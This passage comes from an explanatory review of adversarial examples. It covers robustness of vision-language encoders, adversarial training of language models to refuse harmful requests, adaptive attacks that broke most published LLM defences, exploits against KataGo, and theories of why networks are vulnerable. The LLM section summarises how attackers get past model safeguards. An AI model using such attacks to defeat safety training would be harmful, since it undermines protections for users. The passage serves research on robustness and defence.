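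$$\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2\Big].$$

Here $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ is the new one. The objective requires no labels and keeps the new encoder's output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the unaltered image, so a developer can install the new encoder without retraining the language model.

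Schlarmann and colleagues adversarially trained image encoders with L∞ budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. Vision-language models using these encoders were much more robust to altered images when writing captions and answering questions, but performed somewhat worse on clean images. Both budgets are smaller than the 8/255 usually used for CIFAR-10, and the training does not defend against attacks made through the text input.

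### Language models

Text is made of discrete units called tokens, so an attacker cannot change a word by 8/255. Searching over possible texts is slow, so generating fresh attacks at every training step takes a lot of compute. But a language model converts each token into a vector, and a developer can use gradients to perturb those vectors, as PGD does with pixels.

In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models, with between two and seven billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests even when an attacker perturbed the models' internal vectors. They also trained the models on ordinary conversations to keep them useful. The models became more robust to attacks made of real text as well, a quite different kind of attack that this training had not included. As a side effect, some of the models refused harmless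 requests that resembled harmful ones.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, first released in 2024, Nikolaus Howe and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more robust without explicit safety training. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. Spending more computation on an attack steadily raised its success rate, even against adversarially trained models. Attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did at every model size tested, though the trends left open whether defenders might gain the advantage with much larger models.

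Language-model defences have done worse in tests by outsiders than in tests by their own developers. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve recent defences, some of which relied on training against attacks. Most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences' developers had reported success rates near zero.

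### Go programs

In the board game Go, the attacker chooses moves instead of pixel values. Tony Wang and colleagues showed in 2022 that a program trained to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, could beat it in more than 97% of games, although the attacking program loses to human amateurs. Its most effective strategy is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly rates as safe until it is too late to prevent the ring's capture.

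*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), by Tom Tseng and colleagues, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own training on hand-constructed positions containing such rings. The second alternated between training a new attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. The trained defences did well against the attackers they had already faced. But new attackers trained against each defended program won most of their games, usually with variations on the same ring strategy. Adversarial training had taught the program to handle particular versions of the ring, but not to judge rings correctly in general.

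## Are networks too nonlinear or too linear?

Adversarial training protects best against attacks that resemble the ones used in training, so it must change something fairly specific in the network. A common view is that it changes nonlinear structure, which makes the network's output bend and jump unpredictably between its training images and lets an attacker follow the gradient to places where the network goes wrong. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear.

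The dispute depends on the difference between slope and curvature. The slope of a function is how fast its output changes as the input moves in some direction, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. A linear function can be extremely steep, but its curvature is zero everywhere.

### The case for nonlinearity

Without nonlinear components, a deep network would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The nonlinearity also matters at the scale of real attacks. If a network's loss were linear within the attacker's budget, one FGSM step would find the worst perturbation and further steps would not help. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) reports that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attacked with a budget of 4/255, had an accuracy of 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under 20 steps of PGD. The PGD runs of Mądry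 and colleagues also ended at many separate maxima, whereas a linear loss has its maximum at a single corner of the box of allowed perturbations.

Szegedy and colleagues proposed the original version of this view, describing adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely find. They might be so rare that a test set almost never contains one, yet so densely scattered that one lies near almost every image.

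They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers. A real number picked at random is virtually certain to be irrational, but it has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turn the analogy into a classifier that has to tell positive numbers from negative ones. It answers correctly for every irrational number and wrongly for every rational one. On random test numbers it makes no errors, but every test number has an adversarial example arbitrarily close to it.

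The pocket hypothesis explains why networks do well on test images and why random noise seldom fools them. As Tanay and Griffin point out, it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know how often the pockets occur.

### How far a network can amplify a change

Szegedy and colleagues also calculated how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a small change to its input. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_k$ and replaces negative results with zero. If two inputs differ by a vector $r$, the outputs of layer $k$ differ in length by at most

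$$L_k \|r\|, \qquad L_k \le \|W_k\|,$$

where $\|W_k\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. The bound for the whole network is the product of the bounds for its layers. For AlexNet's five convolutional layers they were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and for its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. These multiply to about 790,000, leaving aside the normalisation layers.

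This is a worst case that the network may never approach. The network would reach it only if each layer mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction that the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that a small bound would rule out adversarial examples but a large one does not prove that they exist.

The calculation is weak evidence for nonlinearity because it bounds the slope but not the curvature. All of the stretching comes from the matrices, which are linear. Replacing negative values with zero never increases the difference between two outputs. For example, outputs of 3 and 5 remain 2 apart, while outputs of −3 and 5 become 0 and 5, which reduces their difference from 8 to 5.

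Some of their other results fit the pocket hypothesis badly. They attacked both linear classifiers and deep networks on MNIST, and measured the average change per pixel needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. This was 0.062 for the linear classifier with the least weight decay, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. The linear classifier was about as easy to fool as the deep networks, although it has no nonlinearity that could create pockets.

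Transfer is a second difficulty. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images in half and trained networks on each half. One network's adversarial perturbations, enlarged to 0.1 per pixel, caused a 43% error rate in a network trained on the other half, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If pockets were accidents of training, two networks with no training images in common should not share so many of them.

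### The linear hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues replied that adversarial examples don't require nonlinearity. As the worked linear score showed, thousands of tiny input changes whose signs match the weights can add up to a large change in the output. They argued that deep networks behave similarly because developers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. ReLU and maxout units are linear over large stretches of their input, and developers tune sigmoid networks so that the units stay mostly in the nearly straight middle of their S-shaped curve.

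"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Its main evidence is the success of FGSM, which is derived from a linear approximation. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate of a shallow softmax classifier, whose scores are exactly linear, to 99.9%. This was only about ten percentage points higher than the error rate of a deep maxout network.

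Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether adversarial examples sit in small pockets. Starting from an image of a 4, they moved along the FGSM direction and plotted the maxout network's score for each digit. The scores followed a few long straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide, continuous range of distances. They concluded that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. A perturbation only needs to point broadly along the gradient and be large enough.

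This would explain transfer too. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, a direction that fools one should fool the others into the same wrong answer. To check, they gave adversarial examples built on the maxout network to two shallow models, the softmax classifier and a radial-basis-function (RBF) network, whose units respond strongly only near a particular point in input space. On images that both the maxout network and the shallow model got wrong, the softmax classifier chose the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

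The higher agreement with the linear model supports the hypothesis. But the RBF network's 54.3% agreement is also far above chance, since there are nine wrong digits to choose from. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the RBF network behaves partly linearly. It could equally mean that some digits look alike, so any classifier would confuse them in the same way.

Averaging several networks also tests for accidental pockets, because accidents in different networks should cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points. The group misclassified 91.1% of examples perturbed to fool all twelve networks together, and still misclassified 87.9% of those perturbed to fool just one.

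### Radial-basis networks

If too much linearity is the problem, a strongly nonlinear model should resist attack. The output of an RBF unit peaks at one point and falls towards zero in every direction, so a long step away from the data lowers an RBF network's confidence, whereas a linear score keeps growing.

Under FGSM at 0.25, the RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of MNIST digits, but its average confidence was 1.2% on those mistakes and 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues also fed the models 10,000 images of random noise and counted any confidence above 50% as an error. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of them and the RBF network on none.

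The RBF network thus lowers the confidence of its mistakes more than their number. The test also favours the network, because FGSM assumes a linear loss and is least reliable against nonlinear models like this one. A multi-step attack might have found confident errors. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version nonlinear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data poorly. They saw a general tension between making a model easy to train and making it hard to fool.

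### Linear classifiers that are not vulnerable

Tanay and Griffin accept that linear classifiers can have adversarial examples but deny that linearity in many dimensions is enough to cause them. Adding pixels increases the effect of the attack, but it can also increase the score the attack has to overcome. If both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, adding pixels doesn't make the classifier easier to fool.

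They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels, which gave 51 times as many pixels, and training a linear support vector machine (SVM) on each size. To fool each classifier on 99% of test images, they needed perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

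Enlarging an image is a special case, however. Tanay and Griffin interpolated the new pixels from old ones, so they mostly repeat information, and the score grows in proportion to the number of pixels. When the weights' signs are unrelated to the image, the score typically grows only with the square root of that number, and extra dimensions do help the attacker.

Their second example is a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image has 100×100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight all 5,000 pixels on the right equally. If each of those weights is 1, a white image scores 2,500 above the boundary, and an attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255 can lower the score by 157. To change the label, the attacker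 has to turn the right half past mid-grey, where a person would also see an image halfway between the two classes.

A linear classifier's robustness therefore depends on the image's score relative to the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues showed how large that sum can become. Their argument does not predict which tasks will produce classifiers with large weights and small scores.

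Tanay and Griffin also doubt that we can learn much about deep networks from the MNIST results. The perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are clearly visible, and the SVM's weights look like an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted from it. The perturbation that made GoogLeNet mistake a panda for a gibbon was invisible in the image and looked like noise when viewed on its own.

### Boundary tilting

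Tanay and Griffin prefer an explanation based on the fact that real images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part. Training does little to constrain the boundary outside it, so the boundary may tilt and run very close to the data.

Suppose the data vary in two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 0.001 in the second. A good boundary separates the points by their position in the first direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate the effect of tilting such a boundary towards the second direction, from 9° to 81°. If the data are normally distributed, only 0.2% of the points change label, so accuracy hardly changes. But a point 1 unit from the centre in the first direction is 0.99 units from the boundary before the tilt and 0.16 units from it afterwards, so the smallest perturbation that changes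 its label becomes about a sixth as large.

Tanay and Griffin measure a linear classifier's vulnerability by the angle between its weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier. The nearest-centroid classifier labels an image by whichever class average is closer, so its boundary lies halfway between the two averages. Some deviation from it may be worthwhile because it improves accuracy, but tilting further towards directions in which the data barely vary makes the classifier more vulnerable with no benefit. In their experiments with SVMs, the strongest adversarial examples came from overfitting, and enough regularisation (a penalty that keeps the weights small) avoided them.

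Boundary tilting can explain adversarial examples even when the boundary is perfectly flat, so it contradicts the pocket hypothesis. It is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic and adds the missing condition that the weights must be large in directions that contribute little to the score of real images. Adversarial training removes these same weights from a linear classifier.

The mathematics covers only linear classifiers, so its application to deep networks is a conjecture. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the conjecture by proposing that adversarial training straightens the tilted boundary. The loss gradient should then point along directions in which real images vary, and attacks should produce images that look more like real ones. Training against stronger attacks did move adversarial examples closer to the set of natural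 images, but other explanations predict the same result.

The pocket hypothesis's claim that adversarial examples have low probability has held up better than its claim that they lie in pockets. If adversarial examples lie off the set of real images, a model of the data should assign them low probability. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an MNIST classifier that detected targeted adversarial examples this way, but also cites work arguing that adversarial examples can occur where real data are common.

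### Counting the linear pieces

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions and the network computes an exactly linear function within each one. The slope changes only where the input to some unit crosses zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents a method that finds every such change along a straight line between two images. If a unit's input rises steadily from −1 to 3 along the line, it crosses zero a quarter of the way along, and a new piece begins there. The method repeats this calculation layer by layer.

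One study counted the linear pieces crossed by the line between a test image and its FGSM version, using networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The line passed through many pieces, so the networks were not truly linear at this scale. It also generally crossed more pieces than a line of the same length in a random direction. For ordinarily trained networks on one of the datasets, the median ratio of FGSM crossings to random crossings was 1.36, though in about a quarter of cases the FGSM line crossed no more pieces than the random one.

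Many pieces could still have almost the same slope, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was above 250%. They conclude that their results falsify the core assumption of the linear hypothesis.

This refutes the claim that the network is linear between an image and its adversarial version, but Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation can hold without full linearity. The attack succeeds as long as the loss keeps rising along the chosen direction, even if the rest of the gradient changes completely. A few images with an initial gradient close to zero can also make an average relative error very large.

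Networks trained to be robust, either on PGD examples or with DiffAI, a method that trains on provable bounds, had up to five times fewer pieces along the same lines. Sotoudeh and Thakur left open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust or being robust gives it fewer pieces.

### Curvature after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss directly. The second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values form a matrix called the Hessian. For a CIFAR-10 image, this matrix has 3,072 eigenvalues, which give the curvature in different directions. The researchers estimated the eigenvalues by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart, because the scores of a ReLU network have zero curvature at almost every point, even when they bend over longer distances.

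Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took a trained ResNet-18, trained it further on adversarial examples for 20 passes through the data, and averaged the eigenvalues over 100 test images. The original network had high curvature in a few directions and little in the rest, and the extra training greatly reduced the high values. With perturbations of size 4/255, accuracy rose to 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under 20-step PGD, so the two attacks became almost equally effective. They note the paradox that such a network is harder to fool even though effective attacks on it are easier to compute.

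To show why curvature might matter, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let $g$ be the gradient at the image, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue and $c$ the increase in loss that changes the label. The shortest successful perturbation $r^*$ then satisfies

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right),$$

and the bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. Suppose that $c$ is 0.6 and the gradient has length 1. With no curvature, the attacker has to move 0.6 units. With $\nu = 5$ the distance is 0.33, and with $\nu = 50$ it is 0.14. A loss with no curvature at all but a gradient of length 4 is nearly as vulnerable, at 0.15. High curvature and a steep slope are both sufficient to bring adversarial examples close to the image.

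*Exploring perceptual straightness in learned visual representations* (2026) reports a related effect on the curvature of the path that a network's internal representation follows as its input changes gradually, as in a video. Adversarial training strongly reduced this curvature in both ResNet-50 and AlexNet, while networks built to withstand image corruptions showed no such reduction.

### Penalising curvature instead of attacking

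Lower curvature might cause robustness or merely accompany it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this with a method called CURE, which fine-tunes a network without training it on adversarial examples. It adds to the loss the penalty

$$\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the image and $z$ is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero if the gradient stays the same over a distance $h$.

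On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, CURE raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD from 0.0% to 36.3%, and that of a wide residual network from 0.0% to 41.4%. Mądry and colleagues' published results for adversarial training were 43.7% and 45.8%. Running PGD for 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that doesn't use gradients left it at 44.5%, so there was little sign of gradient masking.

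The distance over which CURE enforces linearity is uncertain. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $h$ to 1.5 and say that pixel values run from 0 to 255, which would make the distance only 0.03 per value. If the values ran from 0 to 1 instead, the distance would be almost 7/255 per value, close to the attack budget.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured linearity over the whole allowed region. They searched for the perturbation at which the linear approximation is most wrong:

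$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)\,\big|.$$

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, $\gamma$ was around 10 for networks trained on one-step or two-step PGD examples, and around 0.1 for networks trained with four or more steps. Under a strong attack, the one-step and two-step networks had 0.0% accuracy, and the others had about 46%.

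Their alternative to adversarial training, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both $\gamma$ and the change in loss that the gradient predicts at the same perturbation. The sum of the two limits how much any allowed perturbation can change the loss. They compared methods on the same wide residual network at 8/255, using an untargeted PGD attack on the scores and a stronger one that targeted every wrong class in turn.

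| Training | Clean accuracy | Untargeted attack | All classes targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Penalising nonlinearity therefore produces about as much robustness as adversarial training, and slightly more with LLR. CURE does less well. In Qin and colleagues' tests, a published CURE network had 37.6% accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 44.5% for Mądry and colleagues' published network.

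The clearest evidence comes from a version of LLR that penalised only $\gamma$ and searched for it with two gradient steps. Its accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.5%, compared with 0% for two-step adversarial training. A network can withstand a weak attack by making its loss surface more nonlinear, but penalising $\gamma$ directly discourages this. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the same approximation error to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

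On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, LLR had 47.0% accuracy under an untargeted attack on 1,000 test images, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR took 7 hours to train and adversarial training took 36 on the same hardware. At 16/255, LLR no longer had an advantage. It reached 6.1% and adversarial training 6.3%, and its clean accuracy was 51.2% compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues observe that perturbations of this size are visible and seem to add parts of other objects to the picture.

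### A curved loss on a straight network

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the network's scores. The loss is a curved function of the scores, so the two sets of results may be compatible, although they seem contradictory and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present them that way.

A linear classifier with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin, has a linear score but a curved loss. As an attack moves an image from a margin of 5 to −5, the gradient of the loss becomes about 150 times larger. At a given level of confidence, the curvature of this loss is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Halving the slope of the score therefore reduces the curvature to a quarter, although the score is linear both before and after the change.

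A penalty on the curvature of the loss is therefore partly a penalty on slope. Qin and colleagues' own analysis relies on this. They approximate the scores as linear near the image, so that all the curvature comes from the loss function, and derive the bound

$$|\delta \cdot \nabla_x \ell(x)| \;\le\; \sqrt{2\gamma / p},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct label, if the error of the approximation is negligible. Suppose that $p$ is 0.9 and $\gamma$ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.105. The gradient term can add at most 0.471 and the deviation from linearity at most 0.1, which gives 0.676. This is below the threshold of 0.69, so no allowed perturbation can change the label. A small $\gamma$ gives this protection because it limits the slope as well as the bending.

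The scores of ordinary networks also bend, as Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradients indicate. The direction of greatest curvature gives a further hint, because it would match the gradient's direction exactly if the scores were linear and the attack involved only two classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between the two directions averaged 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. So the ordinary network probably has a good deal of curvature of its own, much of which adversarial training removes.

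### Whether attacks reveal nonlinear structure

Whether a network is too linear or too nonlinear depends on the size of the perturbation. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so it is exactly linear for perturbations small enough to stay within one piece. At 4/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 is linear enough for one FGSM step to fool it on about three in five of the CIFAR-10 images it would otherwise label correctly. To fool it on nearly all the rest, the attacker has to account for how the gradient changes along the way. After adversarial training, a linear approximation of the loss is fairly accurate for perturbations up to 8/255. The long straight segments that Goodfellow and colleagues plotted extend much further, but they come from one MNIST image and one direction.

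Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples, so "nonlinear structure" is a poor summary of what the attacks show. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues needed perturbations of about the same size to fool linear classifiers as to fool nonlinear networks. Every vulnerable model has a steep slope in some direction that matters little for ordinary images. In deep networks, curvature also brings adversarial examples closer to the original images and makes PGD much more effective than FGSM.

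A gradient attack also depends on some linearity, because it uses the gradient at one point to predict the loss at the next. Very sharp bends in the loss mask the gradient, as in the networks that Qin and colleagues trained on one or two PGD steps.

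## The explanation from high-dimensional geometry

Another explanation is based on the number of input values rather than the slope or curvature of a particular trained network. In a space with thousands of dimensions, misclassified inputs can make up a very small fraction of the space and still lie close to almost every point. If images behave like points in such a space, any network that makes occasional mistakes will have adversarial examples, whatever its internal structure.

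### Concentration of measure

On a globe of radius 1, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane through the equator, compared with about 97% on a sphere of the same radius in 500 dimensions. Each coordinate of a random point on a unit sphere in $n$ dimensions roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. For $n = 500$ this is 0.045, so a point more than 0.1 from the plane is over two standard deviations out. The same holds for every plane through the centre, since any of them could serve as the equator. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

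If a classifier's boundary divides a high-dimensional sphere in half, almost every point on the sphere lies close to that boundary, whatever its shape. A cap is the part of a sphere beyond a flat cut, such as the region north of the Arctic Circle. By the isoperimetric inequality, a cap has fewer points just outside it than any other region of the same size. A classifier's errors are therefore farthest from the other points when they form a cap, and in high dimensions even a cap that covers little of the sphere extends almost to the equator.

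### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built an artificial task on which they could measure this exactly. Every input is a random point on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere it is on. If a network mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

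$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that the network mislabels 0.1% of points in 500 dimensions. The best arrangement is a cap that starts 3.09 standard deviations from the equator, at a height of 3.09/√500, or 0.14. Almost all other points are near the equator, so they are about 0.14 from an error. Two random points on this sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

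On a circle, by contrast, errors covering 0.1% of the circumference could all lie in one short arc, and the average distance to them along the circle would be about 1.57. The table gives the limit for a sphere in 500 dimensions and in 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image.

| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.104 | 0.042 |
| 0.1% | 0.138 | 0.056 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.233 | 0.094 |

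The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as the error rate falls. To double that distance from 0.14 to 0.28 in 500 dimensions, a developer would have to reduce the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in three billion.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so that the correct label never changes. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. When they repeated the training in fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

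They trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes to see whether the network's design mattered. The largest network had eight layers and 29 million weights. In all three designs, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for the network's error rate, yet almost every point was still near an error.

However, a classifier can solve this task perfectly, so adversarial examples are not inevitable here. One of the three designs squares the outputs of its hidden layer, which makes its boundary an ellipsoid with 500 coefficients. The network makes no errors if every coefficient is between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, it learned such a boundary. With a million examples, most of the coefficients were outside that range, yet its estimated error rate was at most one in a hundred billion, because the mistakes in different coefficients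 cancelled out for a typical point.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the network had adversarial examples again. Ordinary training rewards confidence on typical points, and it can increase that confidence by making a perfect boundary imperfect.

### Limits for any classifier

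Photographs do not lie on two spheres, so other researchers looked for limits that apply to more realistic data. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generative model produces the images. The model draws $d$ random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into a picture, and moving the numbers by some distance moves the picture by at most $L$ times as much. If no class accounts for more than half of the images, then for any classifier

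$$P(\text{a change of length } \eta \text{ or less alters the label}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2}.$$

With $\eta = 2L$, the right-hand side is 0.83. The list of $d$ random numbers, treated as a vector, has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. If we scale the images to the same typical length and $L$ is 1, a change of length 2 is 20% of an image's length when $d$ is 100 and 2% when $d$ is 10,000. Here $d$ is the number of ways in which images vary, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels.

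The same reasoning gives an explanation of transfer. If two classifiers disagree on 5% of images, then for at least 73% of images a single change of length $2L$ or less alters the labels from both classifiers.

The theorem covers every classifier, including the human visual system. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes cannot fool people, no smooth, high-dimensional generative model can describe natural images. A reader can therefore take the result as an argument either that adversarial examples are unavoidable or that the theorem's assumptions are false.

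Fawzi and colleagues calculated the limit for CIFAR-10 using a generative model that makes each image from 100 random numbers. For a quarter of the images, some change of at most 10% of the image's length must fool any classifier. In practice, changes of 0.02% fooled an ordinary wide residual network on the same proportion of images, and changes of 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained one. These networks are therefore 500 and 50 times more fragile than the theorem requires. Part of the gap may come from a loose estimate of $L$, as they acknowledge, but the theorem does not explain most of these networks' vulnerability.

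Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, do without a generative model. They treat each class as a probability distribution over the cube of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, relative to spreading it evenly over the whole cube. Then, for any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of images that it either mislabels or that an L2 change of size $\varepsilon$ can push into another class is at least

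$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If the class fills the cube evenly, $U$ is 1, and a change of length 1 is enough for 99.97% of images. Two random points in the cube of CIFAR-10-sized images are about 22.6 apart.

The theorem gives no information about the usual L∞ attack, because with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the formula gives a negative number even when $U$ is 1. A better proof could not show that every classifier is vulnerable to this attack at most points, because some are not. For example, a classifier might divide the cube according to whether one particular pixel value is above or below 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can then change the label only if that one value is already within 8/255 of 0.5, which is true of about 6% of random points.

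### Why photographs escape the theorems

The density $U$ is enormous for any realistic class. If the images of a class used only half of the brightness range for each of the 3,072 values, they would fill $1/2^{3072}$ of the cube. $U$ would then be at least $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\varepsilon$ reached 18.4. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.74. Real photographs fill a far smaller fraction of the cube than the images in this example, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours.

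Enlarging MNIST images did not make Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers easier to fool, and Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for all classifiers. If each pixel becomes a 2×2 block of identical pixels, the L2 change needed to fool every possible classifier doubles, and so does the image's L2 norm. Ordinarily trained networks did become more vulnerable as the images grew, but adversarially trained ones matched the theory. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that training caused the ordinary networks' extra vulnerability.

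Shafahi and colleagues then compared MNIST images enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. The dimensions are almost equal and both datasets have ten classes, yet the networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. The variety of the images therefore matters more than the number of pixels. They suspect that this variety also lowers the best robustness that any classifier could reach on CIFAR-10.

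Gilmer and colleagues had found that the geometry of MNIST also allows errors to be far from most images. They looked for a set of hypothetical errors that contained 1% of the images and was as far as possible from the rest. A flat cut across the direction in which the digits vary most gave an average L2 distance of 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3, so its errors were much closer than the geometry of the digits requires. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an error rate of 1.4% and an estimated distance of 5.0. That estimate is probably much too high, since Tramèr and Boneh later fooled a similar network on most images with L2 changes of length 2.

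In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues measured how concentrated real image datasets are. They searched for a region that contains a given share of the images and has as few other images as possible within the attacker's reach. The region stands for the inputs that a classifier gets wrong. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best region contained about 6% of the test images, and 18.1% were in it or within reach of it. A classifier that was wrong everywhere in that region and nowhere else would have 81.9% robust accuracy.

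Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched only regions bounded by a flat cut and found a much better one. It contained 5.2% of the images, and only 6.3% were in it or within reach of it, so robust accuracy could in principle be 93.7%. They checked the method on normally distributed data, for which the exact answer is 84.13%, and got 84.18%.

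Bartoldson and colleagues' best network has about the same error rate on clean images, 6.3%, but its robust accuracy is 73.7%. Concentration of measure therefore cannot explain why it loses 20 percentage points under attack. Prescott and colleagues do not show how to build the better classifier. Their hypothetical classifier labels everything outside the chosen region correctly, and a network might be unable to learn this, or might need far more training images than exist. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that a limit calculated from the images alone ignores the labels, which also affect how robust a classifier can be.

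*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated on small parts of the input space, and that a stronger version of this condition guarantees that one exists. Here "concentrated" means that the images fill little of the space, almost the opposite of its meaning in the inevitability theorems. For data near a few flat, low-dimensional surfaces, the paper constructs a classifier with provable robustness, but real photographs may not have this structure.

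### The perceptual manifold

Even if a robust classifier for the images exists, the networks that developers train may not be robust. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have adversarial examples at any fixed depth and any width. The proof doesn't cover trained networks.

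Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all possible images that it assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence:

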